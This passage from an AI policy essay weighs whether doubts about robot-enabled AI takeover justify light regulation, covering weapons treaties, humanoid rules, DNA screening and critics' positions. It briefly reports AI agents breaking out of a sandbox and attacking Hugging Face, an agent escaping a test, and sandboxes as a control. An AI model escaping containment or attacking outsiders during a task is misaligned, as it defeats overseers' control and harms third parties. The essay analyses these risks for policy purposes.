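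Some countries have added their own rules. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding ban. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this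 a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. These states could make a treaty outside the convention, as countries did with landmines in 1997. It would set a standard that some states might follow without joining, but without the major military powers it would not bind many of the states most likely to use these weapons.

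The embodiment argument is no reason to care less about such a treaty, because among robots it applies least to drones. A rule that a person must approve each strike would reduce errors and keep someone in place who could refuse an unlawful order. It would be less useful against a hijacked drone if an attacker could fake the approval, so armies would also need to secure the approval system. A treaty would do little to restrain criminals and armed groups directly, though limits on production and sales could make the weapons harder for them to get.

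### Whether to write robot rules early

People who want robot rules soon can accept the actuator version and use it to support their case. If AI systems are less dangerous because they need human hands, each capable robot removes some of that protection. A hijacked robot will not question or refuse an instruction as a worker might. The hostile software update that RAND warns about is the extreme case.

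Rules are also easier to introduce while there are few robots. If annual shipments grow steadily from 50,000 in 2026 to the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, makers will ship about 140,000 humanoids by the end of 2027 and about 1.1 million by the end of 2030. A design rule that applied from 2028 would not cover the first 140,000, and one that applied from 2031 would not cover any of the 1.1 million. Such delays are normal. The Machinery Regulation will apply almost six years after the European Commission proposed it.

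But legislators who act early don't know what form the robots they are regulating will take. Brooks expects that in fifteen years people will use the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups. A law written for two-legged robots with five-fingered hands would not cover most of them. Strict certification could also protect large companies from small competitors before anyone knows which designs are safest.

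The best early rules therefore concern functions that almost any robot will have. A robot should be able to reach a safe state without the internet, and a remote update should not be able to disable that function. For a walking robot, this might mean sitting down before the power goes off. Makers should also send updates to a small part of a fleet first and wait before sending them to the rest. If an attacker corrupted an update for a million robots, starting with 1% of them would expose 10,000 in the first stage. These rules would cost little now and would still be useful if robots remained clumsy for decades. Rules that make sense only for highly capable robots can wait until there is better evidence that such robots are coming.

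### Signs that the bottleneck is lifting

Governments and funders could cheaply track a few measures and give the threat from autonomous robots more weight again if those measures change. The thresholds in the last column are suggestions.

| Sign | Position in 2026 | Change that should restore weight |
|---|---|---|
| Robots maintaining power or computing sites | No public example of a site that does without people | A site runs for a year with no human repairs |
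| Manual skill | Repetitive factory tasks; company demonstrations of household tasks | Outside testers see robots do unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar buildings about as reliably as people |
| Physical work | About 18% of humanoid shipments go to factories and warehouses | Most do, and customers order more after trials |
| Safety near people | Walking robots mostly kept apart from people | Independent certification for work beside people |
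| Price | About $27,000 on average | Much lower prices for robots that already have useful hands |

TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a forecast of nearly 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, or about $27,000 per robot. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, according to International Business Times. Both prices are less than a typical American factory worker earns in a year, so if robots could do the same work, companies would probably be buying far more of them. We would therefore learn little about the bottleneck from further price cuts until robots' hands improve.

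Maintenance of power and computing sites matters most, because it affects whether AI systems could keep running without people. Orders for robots are at best an early sign that machines could do this work. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese state-owned companies placed many of the 2025 orders for humanoids, some of them for power plants and data centres, but also quotes a description of the robots as expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings. A robot that walks around a data centre reading gauges does not show that the site could run without technicians. It would be much stronger evidence if a robot found a failed part, replaced it and restarted the machine.

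A change in this sign should also affect the weight given to other routes. If it led a foundation to cut its discount on robots from 90% to 50%, the weight on robots in the example would rise from 3 to 15. If 40% of the harm from biology and cyberattacks depends on robots, the weight on biology would also rise from 16 to 20, and the weight on cyberattacks from 12.8 to 16.

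## Whether the critics' policy positions follow from their argument

A legislator who finds the embodiment argument convincing still has to decide how to vote on DNA screening, infrastructure security and rules for AI developers. Accepting the argument doesn't commit someone to opposing new AI rules. Some people who make it do oppose them, but others who share their doubts about a robot takeover want more rules.

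### From "no robot takeover" to "no new rules"

Suppose everyone knew that no AI system could ever take over the world with robots. To conclude that AI needs no new rules, a legislator would have to accept three further premises:

- Robots are the main route to large-scale harm.
- Existing law covers the rest.
- Rules on AI models would not help, or would help too little to justify their cost.

If most of the danger comes from other routes, most of it remains after robots are discounted. If existing law doesn't cover those routes, there is a case for new rules at the point of use, such as a duty on DNA suppliers to check orders. Even if the law covers every harmful use, a rule on how companies train, test or release models might prevent some of the harm more cheaply. A single premise would be enough to support the critics' position only in an extreme form. For example, nobody would need laws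 for the other routes if robots accounted for practically all the danger, but in the earlier allocation those routes hold 70 of the 100 points.

Small doubts about each premise also add up. A person who is 80% sure of each of the three premises, for independent reasons, should be only about 51% sure that all of them are true.

The US congressman whom Butterick quotes argued for light regulation, saying that AI might have "very consequential negative impacts" but that these did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". He may have thought that machines will never want to take over, or only that robots will never be good enough. Either way, his remark supports light regulation only if existing law already deals with the other harms and rules on models would add little.

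The congressman could be right about the robot army and still have to worry about two dangers his remark leaves out. One is an AI system that picks targets for a person who controls the weapon. Butterick sees no difference in agency between that system and a two-legged robot with a laser rifle. The other is an AI like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Butterick finds the most believable fictional AI. HAL cannot move around, so it has to act through the ship's systems and by persuading the astronauts.

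The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks many people make this mistake. They find an out-of-control superintelligence implausible and conclude that AI poses no existential risk. In his view, the basic danger is that AI will make powerful technologies easier to create, whoever is in control. But he also partly supports the premise that rules on models would not help. He thinks much *alignment* work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. A perfectly obedient model would help a terrorist as readily as anyone else, but a rule that kept dangerous skills out of models would avoid this problem.

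People who doubt that AI could easily act in the physical world can also work on making AI models safe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, expected that even a misaligned AI with its own goals would need a stable power source, robust ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat. He wrote this in 2022, while working on AI safety at OpenAI.

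### Regulating applications but not research

LeCun, who mainly holds the cognitive version, has long said that governments should regulate applications of AI but not research and development. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He also said the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

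In 2024 Yann LeCun compared AI safety rules to a demand in 1925 for rules on aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made the turbojet safe before it was invented. This is a good argument against detailed rules for machines that nobody knows how to build. But aircraft were already crashing in the 1920s, and in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which had the government license pilots and certify aircraft. Similarly, rules for models that can already break into computer networks don't have to wait until someone builds a model that learns as animals do.

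The cognitive version makes delegation look riskier, so it supports strict rules on which decisions a hospital or benefit office may hand to a language model. LeCun's formula allows such rules, and his argument makes them more urgent.

The case for leaving research alone needs another premise, because a model can help a human attacker without understanding anything. LeCun offered one in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in March 2024. He said that a language model adds little to what a would-be weapon maker can already find with a search engine and a library, and that building a biological weapon is much harder than obtaining instructions for one. This is an actuator argument about people, since the limit is the human's manual skill. The laboratory trial of beginners is consistent with it, at least for models from mid-2025. The argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where a model can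 both write the instructions and carry them out.

In 2026 LeCun also gave a speech in favour of open-source AI. He has argued for years that people will get much of their information through AI assistants, so a few companies should not control all of them. This concern about concentrated power would be just as serious if robots were as nimble as people. To justify publishing a model that can attack networks, he would also need to show that publication helps defenders at least as much as attackers, or that its other benefits outweigh the damage.

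When Elon Musk called for AI regulation in July 2017, Brooks told TechCrunch that a regulation either changes something in the world or applies to nothing, and asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change. He added that regulating self-driving Teslas was a real issue, so he wasn't opposing all rules. His question is useful for judging any proposal. A duty to screen DNA orders would change behaviour, because some suppliers don't screen them now. So would a deadline for reporting that an AI agent has escaped from a test, because developers have sometimes taken months to disclose an escape.

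Fewer rules would have passed in 2017, when AI systems could do less. In an older essay on the future of AI, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Models can now break out of hardened browsers, so that judgement is out of date. More recently, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work within decades, and he may still be right about that. A critic who relies on him for both claims should check when he made each one.

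Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who directs the Internet Governance Project, combines the two versions of the embodiment argument. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He argues that people who fear an all-powerful machine are wrong to credit computers with human motives and to assume that superior calculation brings physical power.

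Mueller's case against broad AI rules doesn't depend on the embodiment argument, since someone who feared robots could still accept it. Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, complains that proposals to govern AI make "the tail of AI applications wag the dog" of the whole digital economy. He argues that many of them are unworkable or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, which could backfire on the people who propose them. This is a serious objection to licensing everything that counts as AI, because a government would have to watch chips, data, software and networks to enforce the licence. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies training the most capable models. It hardly applies to DNA screening, because a supplier can check an order without anyone having to define AI.

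### Securing the physical world

Lee worries more about future AI than LeCun or Mueller does. In September 2025 he reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Understanding AI, under the title *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He wrote that people who think superhuman AI is too far away to worry about are "too complacent". He disagreed with the book mainly about whether such a system would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

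Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI models through training and cannot predict what they will get, much as nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee agrees, but thinks this undermines their claim that a superintelligent AI might take less than a week to learn to design new life forms. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, then living things are probably among them, so the AI would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

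Lee also argues that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. The Manhattan Project's physicists were cleverer than Franklin Roosevelt, but he stayed in charge because only a government could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium. And people facing a hostile AI could ask other AI systems for advice, if rival developers were only a few months behind its developer.

These are good arguments against a sudden conquest by a machine. They apply much less to a human terrorist who wants to copy a known pathogen, because copying needs far fewer experiments than inventing a new organism. Asking other AI systems for advice works only if defenders can get a model nearly as good as the attacker's and use it in time.

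Lee's policy proposals fit the actuator version well, because if people are safe only as long as AI lacks the physical means to harm them, they should guard the places where it could gain those means. In a 2023 essay he recommended keeping people in control of the physical world. In the discussion of that essay on Understanding AI, someone who appears to be Lee replied that people should "avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure", but admitted that they may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. By the summer of 2025 he had added laboratories, writing in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that biological threats might justify more surveillance and regulation of those able to synthesise new viruses.

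One of Lee's readers argued that keeping AI out of the physical world would give up large productivity gains, and that it would be cheaper to make AI systems want what people want, if anyone can work out how. Another suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly to protect jobs. A third proposed that repair robots should take orders only from an operator on site, who could supervise up to ten of them. The supporter of the ban replied that any rule would have to work worldwide, and that a robot's skilled hands are easier to detect than a hidden wireless connection. The economic losses from these rules would be small while robots are clumsy and largest once robots became useful, which is also when the rules would start to protect anyone.

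The reply in the 2023 discussion also rejects trying to prevent the creation of hostile AI. That position doesn't follow from the actuator version of the argument unless physical controls work even against AI systems that nobody has made safe. In the 2025 article, Lee relies partly on sandboxes, closed computing environments that give an agent access only to what its task requires. He also expects people to review an agent's important proposals before anyone acts on them. He argues that they will usually have time, because a factory takes months to build even if an AI system designs it in five minutes.

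A reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot hack its way out. OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of one in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face. Engineers can build stronger sandboxes, and Lee never claimed that agents would cause no harm. But a company that relies on a sandbox needs to know how hard the model inside will try to escape, and it can find out only by testing the model. The argument for securing the physical world therefore also supports some model-level controls.

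In his June 2023 blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier also doubts that AI could cause human extinction. He still thinks catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserves attention, because these systems "affect the world in a direct, physical manner" and are vulnerable to *class breaks*, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. For example, a hacker who finds a flaw in a car's software may get into every car of that model.

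Schneier uses a much broader idea of a robot than Brooks does. In 2017 he wrote that by connecting cars, appliances and power plants to the internet, people were building "a world-size robot". On this view, software has been gaining ways to act physically for years, without needing robotic hands. In *AI and Trust*, a December 2023 essay, he called for laws on AI and robot safety, including rules on when such systems may affect the world. He wanted these laws to restrict the people and companies that control AI. His proposals follow from his premise, since a flaw becomes more dangerous as software controls more equipment. Someone who holds the actuator version could accept them too, because that version also implies that the danger grows as machines gain better ways to act.

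In the 2023 post, Schneier quotes Brooks's prediction that people will meet belligerent but less intelligent machines long before they meet really dangerous ones, and grumpy, annoying and arrogant machines before those. Schneier concludes that new security risks will be visible long before they arrive. This is a reason to postpone rules for machines that don't exist yet. It also makes incident reporting more important, because early signs are useful only if the people who see them report them.

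### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often grouped with these critics, but their argument does not depend on AI lacking a capable body. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to test new tools, retrain staff and redesign their work. A law firm, for example, may take years to adopt software that does no physical work. A robot as dexterous as a person would refute the actuator version of the embodiment argument but would not affect most of theirs.

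Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. Resilience means reducing how much damage a failure or attack does and how long the damage lasts, whatever caused it. Backups, staff who can run a plant by hand, and hospitals with spare capacity all help. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on models will be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also worry that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies, and that a society that relied on restrictions would be badly prepared if a restricted model leaked.

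They also point out that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may read the same whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. An email provider is better placed to judge, because it can see who sent the message, how many copies went out and where the links lead.

Slow adoption supports resilience by giving people time to prepare. But criminals don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator, so they may adopt a new tool much faster than the organisations they attack. The hacker whose agents attacked company websites in the autumn of 2026 needed only a very short prompt. If attackers adopt AI in weeks and water companies take years, slow adoption leaves the water companies worse off.

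Narayanan does not reject rules for AI. In a response to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, quoted in Schneier's post, he, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard argued that people should give more weight to urgent risks, since AI systems were already causing harm and were sure to worsen inequality. Kapoor has gone further and publicly supported one specific new law.

### The open letter of June 2026

In a letter on 4 June 2026, more than 120 people called on US legislators to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text and signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

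The signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines to screen each request for sequences of concern and verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping. They also want suppliers to record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the screening, even if it came from several orders that each looked harmless. The signatories expect people to be less likely to misuse orders they know are traceable.

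The critics ask Congress to act "this session". They suggest that states also consider requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws. The White House policy of November 2026 does part of what they asked, but it binds only buyers with federal money, so their main request is still unmet.

The letter's signatories write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the case for it decades ago. They also describe screening as one of the best understood and least disruptive safeguards in biosecurity. They call the evidence on present threats from AI "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. They note that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory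 procedures in the virologists' own fields.

The critics are right that the case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on a view of AI, since a terrorist with a doctorate might still have to buy DNA even without using AI.

Kapoor signed alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other signatories include the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta, the economist Alex Tabarrok, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and a co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for customers remotely. The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the rule would apply to a different industry. Leaders of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, and their industry would bear the cost. But suppliers that already screen would gain if the law made their competitors pay for screening too.

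LeCun, Narayanan, Lee, Schneier, Rodney Brooks and Milton Mueller are not on the letter's published list of signatories. The Ben Brooks and Ben Mueller who appear there are different people. Their absence doesn't show that the six critics oppose the letter, since the organisers may never have asked them and some people avoid signing letters. Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, regretted it, and wrote that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". Lee's suggestion about regulating laboratories is broadly in line with the letter.

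### Where rules on uses are enough

"Regulate uses, not models" is a coherent position, but how well it works depends on the route to harm. A *control at the point of use* applies when someone acts on a model's output, for example by filling a DNA order or approving a dismissal. A model-level control applies before anyone has chosen a use.

A rule on how AI is used directly constrains people who obey the law. A hospital or benefit office has an address, a budget and lawyers, so the government can tell it which decisions need human approval. There may be many thousands of such institutions, but none of them is trying to hide. Rules on delegating decisions to AI should therefore apply mainly where the AI is used, as the critics say.

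A criminal will ignore a rule on how AI may be used, so somebody else has to enforce it. For biological attacks, the DNA supplier can do this. It sees the sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address, while an AI developer has to guess from a conversation whether a question comes from a vaccine researcher. The supplier's check also works if the customer used a leaked model, a foreign model or no model. The critics' preference for rules on uses follows from their argument here because the supplier is a chokepoint, though some attackers won't need to order DNA.

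There is no comparable intermediary between an attacker and a computer network. An attacker may target any computer with a flaw, and a law cannot make every owner fix the flaw in time.

Openly released models make this harder. Their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a private copy and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see what these users do, close their accounts or take the model back. If the model can attack networks, the developer's last chance to put controls on the model itself is before publication.

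Even a short delay could help a lot. In the earlier patching example, which uses the rate Verizon found, 94% of vulnerable machines are still exposed when attacks begin after five days. If developers hold back the model for six months and defenders learn of the flaws at once, the figure falls to about 10%, or 28% if owners can never fix a fifth of the machines. This assumes that defenders can find the flaws during the delay, which probably requires giving them early access to the model. It also assumes that no other developer publishes a similar model first, which a US rule can't guarantee.

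The argument for DNA screening can also support rules on AI models. Few companies can train the most capable models, so those companies are a chokepoint, as DNA suppliers are, at least until training gets cheaper or somebody publishes an equivalent model. A critic can reply that withholding a model affects every honest user, while refusing a DNA order affects one customer. This objection is a good reason to keep limits narrow, temporary and confined to the most dangerous skills, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

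Mass persuasion has no chokepoint and needs only a small open model, so the critics are right that rules on models would not help much against it. Their alternative is also weak here for the same reasons.

### What the critics can say in reply

A critic can object that this treats the embodiment argument as only about robots. The cognitive version covers every route on which a machine would act for itself, including a self-directed cyberattack. If self-directed machines account for half the weight on every route in the allocation example, discounting them by 90% would cut the total weight from 100 to 55, while the actuator version would cut it only to 73. A person who holds the cognitive version can therefore justifiably worry much less about AI risk overall.

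But the reduction is greater for some rules on models than for others. Tests for hidden aims or a desire for power would become less important, while tests for skill at hacking or biology would remain as important because a person with harmful aims could use the model. So would tests of whether a model attacks outsiders while doing an assigned task, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. The cognitive version of the argument therefore justifies changing what developers test for, but not ending testing.

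Critics can also cite the laboratory trial of beginners, which found no clear uplift. That result is a good reason to doubt confident claims that chatbots have already made bioterrorism easy, and to ask for better evidence before adopting expensive rules. It is a weaker reason to oppose DNA screening, which was worthwhile before chatbots existed, and the result doesn't apply to cyberattacks.

The critics' best general reply is that rules have drawbacks. Small companies find it harder than large ones to pay for tests and lawyers, so strict rules can protect the large companies they are meant to restrain. Limits on cyber tools also slow defenders. These drawbacks count against any rule, whether or not robots are dangerous. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of the disaster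 by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. The embodiment argument can lower the estimated chance of disaster, but the comparison also depends on how well the rule works, which can't be determined from robots' physical abilities.

The table lists a verdict for each policy position. "Follows" means the policy is a reasonable conclusion from the critic's premise, and "compatible" means the policy doesn't contradict that premise.

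| Critic | Premise | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US congressman | No army of evil robots (version unclear) | Light regulation | Needs another premise: existing law covers the other harms and rules on models would add little |
| LeCun | Mainly the cognitive version | Regulate applications | Follows for delegation; compatible elsewhere |
| LeCun | Mainly the cognitive version | Leave research alone and support open-source AI | Needs another premise: models give human attackers little help, or the benefits of openness outweigh it |
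| Brooks | Both versions | Regulate only where a rule would change some behaviour | Compatible |
| Mueller | Both versions | No general regime for governing AI | Needs another premise: such a regime is unworkable or centralises too much power |
| Lee | Actuator version | Keep AI out of control of weapons and infrastructure; perhaps regulate virus laboratories | Follows |
| Lee | Actuator version | Do not try to prevent the creation of hostile AI | Needs another premise: physical controls hold even if models are unsafe |
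| Schneier | AI and robots act physically and share flaws | Safety laws for AI and robots | Follows |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption, not embodiment | Resilience in preference to restricting models | Compatible; needs another premise to reject restrictions: they fail or backfire |
| Kapoor, as a signatory | No particular view of AI | Mandatory DNA screening | Compatible with every position above except a refusal of all new rules |
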